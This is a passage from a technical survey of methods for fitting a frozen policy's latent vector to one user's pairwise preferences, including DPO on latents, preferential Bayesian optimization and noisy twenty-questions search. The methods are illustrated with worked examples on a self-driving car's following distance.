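The loss doesn't depend on which winner beat which loser. Its first term contains only winners and z_w, and its second contains only losers and z_l. Shuffling the losers among the pairs would therefore produce the same two vectors. Ng and colleagues note that this separation lets a program fit both vectors in one batch, because their gradients don't interfere. But it also means that the method has no Bradley–Terry model and estimates no utilities. A clip the passenger loved and one she found slightly less bad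 than its rival count equally as winners.

The method is simple to run. It needs no reference policy and no β, and the winners give z_w a definite target. Ng and colleagues tested its settings on six simulated control tasks, with answers based on task reward:

- Setting u to 0.02 improved scores by about 1–3% over u = 0, which ignores the losers. The benefit was larger when there were few comparisons, and it shrank as u decreased from 0.02 towards zero.
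- The length of the vector, from 2 to 32 numbers, made little difference.
- Three ways of choosing the starting vector also performed about equally well: uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, Gaussian numbers centred on 0.5, and 0.5 for every number. The uniform start was slightly better.
- Performance peaked at around 5,000 updates, dipped a little by 15,000 and then stayed level. That is convenient in practice, because nobody knows in advance when to stop.

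The effect of u is small because the losers' prediction has a weight of only 2%. Almost all the adaptation in these experiments came from imitating the winners.

### The DPO loss on a latent vector

Preference Goal Tuning (Zhao et al., first posted in 2024 and published at ICML in 2026) does use the pairs. It applies the DPO loss to the vector that specifies a frozen policy's goal. This vector, written g in the paper, plays the same role as z.

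The derivation starts from the probability of a whole trajectory τ under a given z:

p_z(τ) = p_0(s_0) · Π_t π_θ(a_t | s_t, z) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Here p_0 is the probability of the starting situation. P describes the environment's dynamics, which in driving means how the car, the road and the other traffic respond to each action. Let z_ref be the vector before adaptation, and p_ref the trajectory distribution that it produces. As in ordinary DPO, the target tilts p_ref towards trajectories with a high utility u(τ), and the constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1:

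p*(τ) = p_ref(τ) · exp(u(τ)/β) / C

The derivation then needs an assumption called realizability: some vector z* makes the frozen policy produce exactly p*. If so, the next steps are the same as for ordinary DPO, and C cancels. Replacing the unknown z* with the vector being fitted gives a predicted probability for each answer:

P_z(τ⁺ preferred to τ⁻) = σ( β log( p_z(τ⁺) / p_ref(τ⁺) ) − β log( p_z(τ⁻) / p_ref(τ⁻) ) )

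Each ratio compares the probability of one and the same trajectory under two latent vectors. The factors p_0 and P are identical in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel and leave only the policy's own probabilities:

log( p_z(τ) / p_ref(τ) ) = Σ_t log( π_θ(a_t | s_t, z) / π_θ(a_t | s_t, z_ref) )

Writing R_z(τ) for this sum, the loss is

L(z) = −E[ log σ( β · (R_z(τ⁺) − R_z(τ⁻)) ) ]

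The program runs the frozen policy over the recorded situations with z and with z_ref, then compares how probable each recorded action is under the two. It therefore needs no model of traffic, but it needs a policy whose action probabilities can be computed.

The cancellation requires that z affect the environment only through the policy's actions. It would fail if z also stiffened the car's suspension, because the same steering would then have different results. The cancellation also doesn't remove luck from the user's answers. If the passenger rejects a drive because a van cut in, the loss makes the car's actions in that drive less likely, even though they didn't affect her judgment. Luck also makes exact realizability implausible in traffic, because the target p* gives extra probability to drives in which no van appears, and no policy can control whether one does.

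Zhao and colleagues treat β slightly differently in their derivation from the one above. They use a single constant for both the noise in the answers and the strength of the tilt, so it cancels and their derived loss contains no β. But the loss they minimise does contain β, which they set by experiment. They chose 0.6 for Minecraft after trying several values on one task, collecting wood, and used 0.3 for a robot arm.

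In each round, the frozen policy makes new attempts with the current vector, which also serves as z_ref. The fitted vector becomes the starting point and z_ref for the next round. The Minecraft experiments used 180 good and 180 bad attempts to fit a vector of 512 numbers. The robot-arm experiments used 10 of each.

The program pairs good and bad attempts at random, so its pairs also don't record comparisons that someone made. Random pairing is valid when every attempt in the good set is better than every attempt in the bad set, as when attempts are ranked by reward. It would not be valid for the passenger's answers, because a clip she preferred to a very bad one may be worse than a clip she rejected in favor of a very good one. The program would have to keep her original pairs.

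### A worked example with following distance

The headway is the gap to the car ahead, in seconds. Suppose z is a single number between 0 and 1, and the frozen policy's headway is Gaussian with mean μ = 1 + 2z seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The reference is z = 0.5, which gives a mean headway of 2.0 seconds. The passenger wants 2.6 seconds, which the policy can match on average with z = 0.8. To keep the calculation short, each clip consists of one headway, and β is 1.

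The log-ratio for a clip with headway h is 2(h − 2)² − 2(h − μ)². When the loser's log-ratio is subtracted from the winner's, the terms in h² cancel, and the DPO margin (the expression inside σ) becomes

margin = 4 · (h⁺ − h⁻) · (μ − 2)

Suppose the passenger's only answer is that she prefers a gap of 2.6 seconds to one of 1.8. The margin is then 3.2(μ − 2). The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so gradient descent pushes μ past 2.6 until z reaches its upper bound of 1, where the car keeps a gap of 3.0 seconds. Stopping the optimiser early would give a shorter gap, but its length would depend on the stopping time.

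Now suppose she also prefers 2.6 seconds to 3.4. The margin for this answer is −3.2(μ − 2), the exact opposite of the other answer's. Any change in μ that raises the log-odds of one answer therefore lowers the log-odds of the other by the same amount. The best compromise is μ = 2.0, so the method leaves the car as it was, even though both answers favoured 2.6 and the new one should have helped by ruling out very long gaps.

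Reconstruction does better with these two answers. Both winners have a headway of 2.6 seconds, and the noise-prediction error for a Gaussian of fixed width is lowest when μ equals the winners' mean. The method therefore finds 2.6, and would have done so after the first answer. The loser vector adds nothing here because the losers, 1.8 and 3.4, also average 2.6, so z_l equals z_w and the correction that u controls is zero.

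The guidance weight v could still distort the fitted headway. If average driving had the same spread and a mean headway of 2.0 seconds, v = 0.5 would turn a fitted headway of 2.6 seconds into 1.5 × 2.6 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.9 seconds.

Reconstruction gives a worse estimate when both clips in a pair are far from what the user wants. Suppose the passenger next sees two clips of tailgating and prefers a headway of 1.2 seconds to 1.0. Her answer is consistent with wanting 2.6 seconds, since 1.2 is closer to it. But the 1.2-second clip is now one of the winners, so their mean drops to (2.6 + 2.6 + 1.2)/3, or about 2.13 seconds. The losers now average 2.07 seconds, and with u = 0.02 the push away from them changes the headway by only about a thousandth of a second. If most of her comparisons had been between tailgating clips, the method would have made the car tailgate.

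Under DPO, this answer correctly counts as mild evidence for a longer gap. The margin is 0.8(μ − 2), and the best μ for all three answers is about 2.08 seconds. This moves the gap in the right direction but leaves it slightly further from what she wants than reconstruction does.

The triplet loss handles all three answers well if the encoder places each clip at its headway. The ideal must be above 2.2 seconds to be closer to 2.6 than to 1.8, and below 3.0 to be closer to 2.6 than to 3.4. A margin of 0.4 seconds narrows the range to 2.4–2.8. The tailgating pair requires only that the ideal be above 1.1 seconds, and its loss has zero gradient above 1.2.

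| The passenger's answers | DPO loss | Reconstruction of winners | Triplet loss, margin 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 s over 1.8 s | 3.0 s, the bound | 2.6 s | anywhere from 2.4 to 3.0 s |
| and 2.6 s over 3.4 s | 2.0 s | 2.6 s | anywhere from 2.4 to 2.8 s |
| and 1.2 s over 1.0 s | 2.08 s | 2.13 s | anywhere from 2.4 to 2.8 s |

The triplet loss works here because this passenger has an ideal point, as the loss assumes. It also requires distances in the latent space to reflect what she cares about. With a latent vector of 16 numbers that also records the type of road, the clip nearest her ideal might match its road type but have the wrong gap.

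### What the DPO loss fits when no latent is right

DPO fails in the example because the realizability assumption is false. With this policy, every choice of z implies a utility that is linear in h, so longer gaps are always better, always worse, or make no difference. The passenger's real utility peaks at 2.6 seconds. The policy would have to concentrate its headways around a preferred value to produce the target p*, but z cannot change the standard deviation. No latent therefore implies the right answers to her comparisons, even though one gives her the right average gap.

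The slope of the line also depends on how strong her preference is. Two passengers may both want a 2.6-second gap, one strongly and the other mildly. If both judge only clips with shorter gaps, the first passenger's more consistent answers will produce a steeper line and a longer estimated gap.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the policy generally cannot represent p* exactly. In that case, they interpret their method as choosing the z whose trajectory distribution p_z minimizes the KL divergence from p* to p_z. They describe this as equivalent to fitting the preference model by maximum likelihood, which is a mistake because the two problems can have different solutions when no z reproduces p* exactly.

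Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does fit. They studied language models whose weights change, but the argument holds for any family of policies with adjustable numbers, including a frozen policy with an adjustable z. With unlimited answers from a Bradley–Terry user, DPO minimises

Σ_pairs n_pair · KL( true answer probabilities ‖ answer probabilities implied by z )

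where n_pair is the number of times that the user compared that pair. The result therefore depends on which pairs the program happened to show, as well as on what the user wants.

In the headway example, the two problems have different solutions, and DPO's solution depends on how often each pair is shown. Suppose the passenger's utility is −2(h − 2.6)². With β = 1, the target p* is a Gaussian centred on 2.3 seconds, and the latent closest to it in KL divergence has μ = 2.3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would choose 2.6 seconds over 1.8 seconds 78% of the time, and over 3.4 seconds equally often. If the program shows each pair equally often, DPO stays at 2.0 however many answers it collects. If she always picks 2.6 but sees the pair with 3.4 three times as often as the pair with 1.8, DPO's best μ is about 1.66 seconds, so the method shortens the gap even though she wants it longer.

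Gopalan and colleagues prove with a similarly small example that such reversals can happen. A policy chooses among three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a single number θ sets their probabilities in the proportions e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The policy starts with θ = 0, so all three are equally likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the responses worth 2 and 1. DPO raises θ to favor the response worth 2, which also makes the best response less likely. With β = 2, θ approaches 0.5 and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.88. This happens even with unlimited, unbiased comparisons, so more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

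Smaller families of policies are more exposed to this problem because they can represent fewer utilities, and a 16-number latent gives a very small family compared with millions of weights. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) derives upper bounds on the error of DPO for a simple class of policies and on the error of learning a reward model first. When realizability fails, both bounds contain a term that does not shrink as the number of comparisons grows. The bounds allow a lasting error but don't prove that one occurs in a given case.

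Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss so that the policy alone does not have to fit every answer. They tested it on toy problems and language models. Another option is to fit the user's utility separately and then search for the z with the highest expected utility. In the headway example, a reward model that could represent a peak would learn from the passenger's second answer that 3.4 seconds is too long. However, twenty answers may be too few to locate the peak when a utility depends on many features.

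Repeating the whole procedure, as Zhao and colleagues do, also reduces the problem. Their program collects new attempts with the current vector, so the clips stay centred on the policy's current behaviour. At a reference of 2.0 seconds, most clips have gaps between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds. The passenger would usually prefer the longer gap, so μ would rise. Once the reference reached 2.6 seconds, about as many gaps would be too long as too short, and the vector would stay roughly where it was. The worked example went wrong partly because the reference was 2.0 seconds while the comparisons were balanced around 2.6.

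Zhao and colleagues report consistent gains for up to three rounds, which fits this account. But each round requires new answers. Splitting twenty answers across three rounds would leave six or seven per round, and an unlucky set could move the vector in the wrong direction.

### Tests of winners-only imitation and other losses

Ng and colleagues obtained nearly all of their improvement by imitating winners alone, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that this usually failed. On four Minecraft tasks, they fitted the latent vector to only the good attempts and compared the result with DPO on good and bad attempts. Imitation raised the score slightly on one task, from 3.14 to 3.28, and lowered it on the other three. In the worst case, the success rate fell from 42.0% to 18.2%, whereas DPO raised it to 57.2%. Changing all the policy's weights by imitation had much the same effect, lowering the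 success rate on that task to 15.0%, so the small size of the latent vector was probably not the cause.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of any penalty for common but poor behaviour. Good and bad attempts in Minecraft share most of their actions, since both involve a lot of walking and looking around. Imitation mostly fits these shared actions, while in the DPO loss they largely cancel between winner and loser. The experiments of Ng and colleagues were more favourable to imitation because their clips came from recordings that often differed greatly in quality, and their encoder had learned to summarise those differences. None of these studies ran both losses on the same policy and answers, so this explanation remains a guess.

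Zhao and colleagues tried two other pairwise losses besides DPO for fitting the latent vector, IPO and SLiC-HF. IPO replaces the logistic curve with a squared error around a fixed target margin, so it does not reward ever larger margins. SLiC-HF uses a hinge loss, which, like the triplet loss, is zero once the margin is large enough, and adds a term that keeps the policy near the reference. DPO scored highest on four of the six tasks, and IPO and SLiC-HF on one each. Every loss improved on the pretrained policy on every task, except SLiC-HF on one, where success fell from 42.0% to 34.4%.

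In the headway example, IPO fixes one of DPO's two failures. The version that corresponds to DPO with β = 1 has a target log-ratio margin of 2, so after the single answer "2.6 over 1.8" it stops at about 2.63 seconds instead of moving all the way to the bound. This value is close to 2.6 only by coincidence. After the answer "2.6 over 3.4", IPO returns to 2.0 seconds just as DPO does, because changing the loss does not let the policy represent a peak.

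The starting vector mattered little in Minecraft, as in preference inversion. Zhao and colleagues started from five different prompts for collecting wood, and after training, all five vectors outperformed the best hand-selected prompt.

These Minecraft results used reward to decide which attempts were good, except on a climbing task, where people ranked the attempts and the program learned from 40 good and 40 bad ones. On a skill rating based on human judgments, the pretrained policy scored 24.8 and the adapted one 26.0, each with an uncertainty of about 0.9. Zhao and colleagues concede that the ranking is not very certain. Even these judgments measured how well the policy followed an instruction, because the task was to climb a hill step by step.

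## Searching the latent space by choosing which behaviours to compare

Gradient descent on z uses whatever comparisons the passenger has made. This caused a problem in the headway example, because the fitted gap depended on which pairs the program happened to show her. A program can instead choose the pairs. It shows her two behaviours, records which one she prefers, updates its estimate of which latent vectors she would like, and uses that estimate to pick the next two.

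Such a search needs no gradient. The program only has to run the policy with a chosen z and show the result, so the search works even if only the manufacturer can read the policy's weights. The drawback is that the program can't prepare all twenty pairs in advance, so the passenger has to wait after every answer while it generates new clips.

### Preferential Bayesian optimization

Engineers often tune controllers with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) reviews 110 papers that did this on real hardware. Preferential Bayesian optimization uses comparisons between trials instead of the numerical score usually needed for each one. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous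 Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt et al., 2025) applies this method to the driving style of a simulated car.

The method starts with a belief about the user's utility function u(z) before she has answered anything. This belief is a Gaussian process, which means that the utilities at any set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. Their mean is zero, and a common choice of covariance falls with distance:

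κ(z, z′) = exp( −‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²) )

The length-scale ℓ sets how far an answer's influence extends. If ℓ is large, learning that the user likes one vector also raises the estimate for vectors farther away.

The model also needs a rule that connects utilities to answers. It assumes that the user perceives each utility with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation s and picks whichever seems higher. This gives the probit likelihood:

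P(z_a preferred to z_b) = Φ( (u(z_a) − u(z_b)) / (√2 · s) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. In their paper on *POLAR*, a software toolbox for tuning robots from preferences, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) found that the logistic curve worked better because it assigns a higher probability to large mistakes.

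After some answers, the program looks for the most probable utilities û at the points it has shown. If K is the matrix of covariances between those points, û minimises

S(u) = −Σ log Φ( (u(z⁺) − u(z⁻)) / (√2 · s) ) + ½ uᵀK⁻¹u

where the sum runs over the comparisons, with z⁺ the winner and z⁻ the loser of each. The first term rewards agreement with the answers, and the second penalises utilities that the prior considers unlikely. The exact posterior isn't Gaussian, so the program replaces it with a Gaussian centred on û, a step called the Laplace approximation. With Λ for the curvature of the first term at û, and κ_z for the covariances between a new point z and the points already shown, the belief about u(z) has

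mean μ(z) = κ_zᵀ K⁻¹ û

variance v(z) = κ(z, z) − κ_zᵀ (K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ κ_z

Finally, an acquisition rule chooses the next pair. Theiner and colleagues use the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

EUBO(z_a, z_b) = E[ max( u(z_a), u(z_b) ) ]

The program shows the pair for which this value is highest. A pair scores well if both behaviours look good, or if the program is unsure about them, because then one may turn out to be very good. An older rule, Thompson sampling, draws random utility functions from the posterior and shows the best point of each. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) report in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* that EUBO and a version of it for larger batches outperform Thompson sampling. After the last question, the program gives the user the z with the highest mean utility.

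### One round by hand

Suppose z is a single style number and the policy's average headway is 1 + 2z seconds, as in the headway example. The program considers z = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The steps are coarse because people can't tell very similar behaviours apart, which is also why Tucker and colleagues build coarse steps into their toolbox. Let ℓ = 0.3, and let √2 · s = 1 to keep the formulas short.

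The program first shows the passenger 0.25 and 0.75, which give gaps of 1.5 and 2.5 seconds. She prefers 0.75. The prior covariance between these two points is exp(−0.25/0.18), or about 0.25, so the difference d between their utilities has a prior variance of 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. Minimising S(u) then means minimising −log Φ(d) + d²/(2 × 1.5), which gives d = 0.65. The prior is the same at both points, so this difference splits evenly between them, giving û = 0.33 at 0.75 and −0.33 at 0.25. According to these estimates, she would choose 0.75 again 74% of the time.

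The mean formula extends the result to the other settings:

| z | Headway | Mean utility after one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 s | −0.29 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 s | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 s | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 s | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3.0 s | 0.29 |

The program is still very unsure. At 0.75, the standard deviation has dropped only from 1 to 0.92.

Of the ten possible pairs, 0.5 and 1 have the highest EUBO, at 0.63. The pair 0.75 and 1 has the two highest means in the table but comes second, at 0.61, because the settings are neighbours. Their utilities tend to be high or low together, so the better one is unlikely to be much better than the other. Repeating the first question would score only 0.46.

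The passenger wants 2.6 seconds, which is closer to 3.0 than to 2.0, so she probably picks 1. The highest mean is now at 1 (0.52, against 0.28 at 0.75), which overshoots her preference. If a third comparison sets 0.75 against 1 and she picks 0.75, the peak moves narrowly to 0.75 (0.46 against 0.40), and the program has found the best of the five settings after three answers. Unlike the DPO loss in the same example, the Gaussian process can represent a preferred gap that lies between two extremes.

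### A prior built from recorded drivers

Theiner and colleagues searched over five numbers instead of one. Their car follows a planner that repeatedly minimises travel time plus weighted penalties on acceleration, braking, cornering force, and two kinds of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The five weights determine the driving style. With the planner fixed, they play the same role as a neural network's latent vector. The planner enforces limits on grip and road width whatever the weights.

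The ordinary search was too slow for this. Theiner and colleagues found that with more than three parameters it needed an impractical number of test drives, and it also exposed the passenger to unpleasant driving along the way. Their remedy was to answer some questions before the passenger gets in:

1. Several advanced drivers drove a total of 22 laps of a 2.4 km handling track. They had instructions to drive either comfortably or quickly, and the laps fell into five styles.
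2. A statistical model summarised four of the styles by giving the typical driving and its spread at each point on the track.
3. A program planned a lap for each point on a grid of weights, with five levels per weight and so 3,125 points. It scored each lap by how probable the lap was under the model of human driving.
4. From more than 4.8 million possible pairs, the program kept the 243 with the largest difference in score and entered them as if a user had already answered them.

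The last step could mislead the search if the passenger's taste differs from that of the recorded drivers. Theiner and colleagues therefore gave the 243 artificial answers a much larger noise level s than real answers, so that the passenger's choices outweigh them when the two conflict. Choosing the most lopsided pairs also helps, because these pairs mostly show which styles are bad and give little information about which of the reasonable styles is best.

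In one run, the search without the prior took about 60 comparisons to match the style that the search with the prior had found in its first comparison. It levelled off after about 70 comparisons at a worse style. Over five runs of each method, the search with the prior was consistently better and mostly avoided extreme behaviour such as excessive speed. Each comparison used two full laps, so 60 comparisons in a real car would require 288 km of driving.

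However, the main test used a simulated user whose preferences came from the fifth recorded style. The program computed this user's answers in the same way as for the prior, from the same track and without mistakes, so the prior was close to the truth by design. The prior may fit a real passenger less well, especially since many participants in the study by Schrum and colleagues wanted a car that drove more cautiously or more aggressively than they did.

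### Searching in more dimensions

The Gaussian process estimates a point's utility from nearby points, but in a space of many dimensions most points have no close neighbours. With the example's length-scale of 0.3, if every number in the space lies between 0 and 1, the utilities of two random points at their typical distance have a prior correlation of 0.4 in one dimension. In 16 dimensions the correlation is less than one in a million, so the passenger's answer about one pair would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the space. With a longer length-scale, each answer would inform estimates over more of the space, but this helps only if her utility does vary that slowly.

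Menn and colleagues respond by searching locally. One of their methods, TuRPBO, chooses points to compare from a region around the best point so far. The region grows after several successes in a row and shrinks after several failures. On simulated problems with up to 102 dimensions, the local methods were most useful when there were many dimensions and the utility had steep peaks. Global search remained competitive on smooth problems, and purely local methods were less reliable without a good starting region. A pretrained policy may well provide such a region, since its average behaviour is already competent driving.

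The tests allowed ten comparisons per dimension. That would be 160 comparisons for a 16-number latent vector, eight times as many as the passenger will answer. All the preferences were simulated, and Menn and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may be noisier, inconsistent or dependent on context.

Another limit, described by Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, is that the Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. In a ten-dimensional test, the standard method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. They replace the Gaussian process with a neural reward model. The limit hardly matters with twenty answers, and a passenger would lose patience long before giving enough answers to reach it.

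Choosing which behaviours to compare doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues selected clips on which several copies of their reward model disagreed, and Cercola and colleagues point out that this made results worse on some tasks. A search that always picks the most uncertain candidates may waste comparisons on behaviour that nobody wants. In a two-dimensional test by Cercola and colleagues, the search needed the fewest comparisons when it gave equal weight to uncertain candidates and promising ones.

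### Questions that visibly improve

A person who is teaching a robot also notices which questions it asks. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, argued that efficient questions can leave people thinking that the robot isn't learning. They assume that an encoder has turned each trajectory τ into a vector x(τ), and that the user's utility is linear in it, u(τ) = ω · x(τ). Learning the preference then means learning ω. A standard method shows the set of trajectories Q with the highest information gain:

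H(ranking | Q, ω̂) − E_ω[ H(ranking | Q, ω) ]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and ω̂ is the current estimate of ω. The first term favours sets whose ranking the program can't predict. The second favours sets whose ranking it could predict given the user's ω, which are the sets she would find easy to rank.

The program can't predict a ranking if its estimated utility is the same for every trajectory in the set. Under the linear model, such sets lie at right angles to ω̂, where the estimated utility is zero. As ω̂ approaches the user's true ω, the true utility of these trajectories also approaches zero, so they stay mediocre even as the estimate improves.

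CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) has the opposite problem. It draws candidates from a Gaussian with mean m and covariance C, and the user ranks them. It then moves m towards the highly ranked candidates and stretches C in directions that seem to lead to improvement. The clips get better, but they also become so alike that people struggle to rank them.

CMA-ES-IG, from Dennler and colleagues, combines the two. It draws many candidates from the CMA-ES cloud and shows only a few that are far apart. The 2024 version picks representative candidates to approximate the highest information gain. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper, groups the candidates into clusters and shows the centre of each.

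Both papers simulate 100 users who each rank four trajectories 30 times. The longer paper measures how closely the estimated ω matches the true one, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged over the 30 rankings. Information gain scored higher in 4 and 8 dimensions. In 16 dimensions, CMA-ES-IG scored 0.72 and information gain 0.61, and in 32 dimensions they scored 0.52 and 0.37. Information gain took more than two seconds to choose each question in 16 dimensions, compared with about four milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG.

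The average utility of the clips differed much more. In 16 dimensions, it was 0.67 for CMA-ES-IG, 0.60 for CMA-ES and almost exactly zero for information gain.

The longer paper adds four simulated design tasks, each with a four-dimensional space: a spacecraft's landing, a car's driving, a robot's face and a robot's voice. The clips from CMA-ES-IG were again the best on average. Dennler and colleagues report that the accuracy of CMA-ES-IG stayed within 0.03 of the other methods on all four tasks, but their own averages for the voice task show a gap of 0.05, with 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain.

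In the user study, 14 people aged 19 to 32 taught two robots. A robot arm handed them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small tabletop robot gestured to express happiness, sadness and anger. Autoencoders had compressed 1,000 recorded handovers into four numbers each and 1,500 gestures into six. Everyone used all three methods with both robots, in random order, for five minutes each time. For each question, they ranked three movements, and the robot played the recorded movement closest to each point the method chose. Participants then rated the method on two questionnaires with scales from 0 to 8, and at the end of each block they ranked the three methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best).

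| Method | Ease of use | Robot seemed to adapt | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |

All the differences between CMA-ES-IG and the other two methods were statistically significant, except the difference in ease of use between CMA-ES-IG and information gain. The two papers report the same participants and statistics, so they count as one study.

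Participants clearly preferred CMA-ES-IG, though the ratings differ by less than one point on a nine-point scale. The questionnaires covered the experience of teaching, not whether the final movement was the one the participant wanted. People who see progress may be willing to answer more questions, which would matter a lot for a passenger with a limit of twenty. The study couldn't measure this because it fixed the time. The robots only replayed recorded movements, so the study couldn't show how people would respond to newly generated ones.

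### Tolerating wrong answers

If the program has a finite list of candidate vectors, it can search the list as in twenty questions. It chooses a pair of behaviours to compare for which half the candidates predict one answer and half the other, then discards the half that predicted wrongly. Ten answers can reduce 1,024 candidates to one, but a single wrong answer permanently discards the right candidate.

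*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with an early method called ANOLE. It trains one policy on many tasks that differ only in their reward, such as running at different speeds, and gives each task its own latent vector, or task embedding. It also trains a predictor that, given a task embedding and two trajectories, predicts which trajectory someone with that goal would prefer. For a new task, ANOLE draws a pool of candidate embeddings, collects preferences on ten pairs of trajectories, and keeps the candidate whose predictions match the most preferences.

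To choose the questions, Ren and colleagues borrowed from the Rényi–Ulam game, a version of twenty questions in which some of the answers may be lies. Suppose the program will ask K questions in all and wants to tolerate up to E wrong answers. After k questions, a candidate z that has disagreed with e(z) answers gets the weight

w(z) = Σ C(K − k, j), summed over j from 0 to E − e(z)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. The weight counts the ways in which the remaining answers could still go if z were the right candidate. The sum of the weights over all candidates is known as Berlekamp's volume. For each possible question, the program computes what the volume would be after either answer, and it asks the question for which the larger of the two is smallest.

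With K = 10 and E = 2, every candidate starts with a weight of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. If it agrees with the first answer, its weight becomes 1 + 9 + 36 = 46, and if it disagrees, 1 + 9 = 10. One disagreement therefore removes most of a candidate's influence, but its weight reaches zero only after three.

With this tolerance for wrong answers, ten answers are guaranteed to identify the right candidate from among at most 18, compared with 1,024 if all the answers are reliable. This is because ten answers can come out in 1,024 ways, and each candidate takes up 56 of them.

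Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated movement tasks with ten questions each, flipping each answer with a probability of 20%. ANOLE did better than both random questions and the plain halving strategy, but plain halving did equally well when all the answers were correct. At the 20% error rate, about a third of the runs would contain more than two wrong answers, which is more than ANOLE was designed to handle.

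In a trial with human answers on three of the tasks, 6.2% of the answers were wrong. The person saw the movements on a two-dimensional map with an assigned goal direction, and chose the movement that fitted the goal better. This measures how carefully people follow an instruction, but there would be no known correct answers for a passenger's taste. The predictor is also a problem for personal preferences because it needs training tasks with known rewards, which in the passenger's case would mean answers from many earlier users.

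### How much a comparison can reveal

However well the questions are chosen, each comparison has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information. Locating a point to within a tenth of the range in one dimension means picking one of 10 intervals, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. In d dimensions there are 10^d cells, so the search needs at least 3.32 × d answers, which rounds up to 7 in two dimensions and 54 in 16.

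Wrong answers raise the requirement. If each answer is wrong with probability p, information theory limits the average information per answer to

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 10% this is 0.53 bits, so locating the point reliably takes at least 13 answers in two dimensions and 101 in 16. At the 27% error rate that the Bradley–Terry model gives for a utility difference of 1, each answer provides only 0.16 bits:

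| Wrong answers | Minimum in 2 dimensions | Minimum in 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 54 |
| 10% | 13 | 101 |
| 27% | 42 | 333 |

These are lower limits. Real searches will need more, because each question can only compare one behaviour with another and can't test whether the best point lies in an arbitrary region. By the same calculation, the passenger's twenty answers could locate a point in at most six dimensions if they were all correct, and at most three if 10% were wrong. Ranking several clips at once gives more information per question, up to 2.6 bits for three clips and 4.6 for four, but takes longer.

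Ng and colleagues report results for preference inversion with only ten comparisons and a latent vector of 16 numbers. This is consistent with the limit, because adapting a policy usually doesn't require finding one exact point in the latent space.

One reason is that the clips themselves carry information. Ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 cases, but each case can lead to a complete vector of 16 numbers, because those numbers come from the clips. The passenger doesn't have to specify how hard the car should brake, how smoothly it should steer or how these fit together, because the recorded drive she picks already combines them in a workable way. The clips aren't specific to her, but they show where sensible behaviour lies in the latent space, so she only has to choose among sensible options. Theiner and colleagues put similar information into their prior when they ruled out bad driving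 styles before the first question.

The other reason is that many points may suit her equally well. If she cares only about headway and braking, and these depend on two directions in the latent space, the minimum drops from 54 answers to 7, although the program first has to find out which two directions matter.

Even a random search can help. Suppose the program draws eleven vectors at random and the passenger, who makes no mistakes, finds her favourite in ten comparisons by comparing the best so far with each new one. The chance that this favourite is among the best 10% of all vectors for her is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%, whether the latent space has two dimensions or 16. For the same chance of reaching the best 1%, she would have to compare about 115 random vectors. Even ideal questions would require at least 7 answers, so choosing the questions well could save her at most about 107 comparisons.

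## Inferring the latent vector with an encoder trained on other users

Gradient descent and Bayesian optimization start from scratch with each passenger. A manufacturer that has comparisons from thousands of people can use them to shorten the search. People who like long gaps probably tend to like soft braking too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. A neural network can learn such patterns from earlier users, then map a new user's answers to a latent vector z in one pass, without optimizing z for that user.

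Knowing the earlier users also narrows the search. If every passenger belongs to one of 100 known types, correct answers to seven well-chosen questions can identify the type, whereas even twenty answers can't locate an arbitrary point in 16 dimensions. But a passenger who resembles none of the earlier users may get a vector that suits somebody else.

### Variational preference learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method of this kind (VPL) to address a weakness of ordinary reward models, which average over everyone who supplied comparisons. If half the users want long gaps and half want short ones, the average reward may suit nobody.

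VPL trains two networks together. The encoder q_ψ reads a set D_h of comparisons made by one person h and returns a Gaussian distribution over z. The reward model r_φ(s, z) then scores a situation s for a person with that z. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to answers:

P(A preferred to B | z) = σ( r_φ(A, z) − r_φ(B, z) )

The training data must record which comparisons came from the same person, but VPL needs no other information about users.

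Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the answers averaged over every possible z, but that average has no tractable formula. VPL instead maximises a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm, the evidence lower bound:

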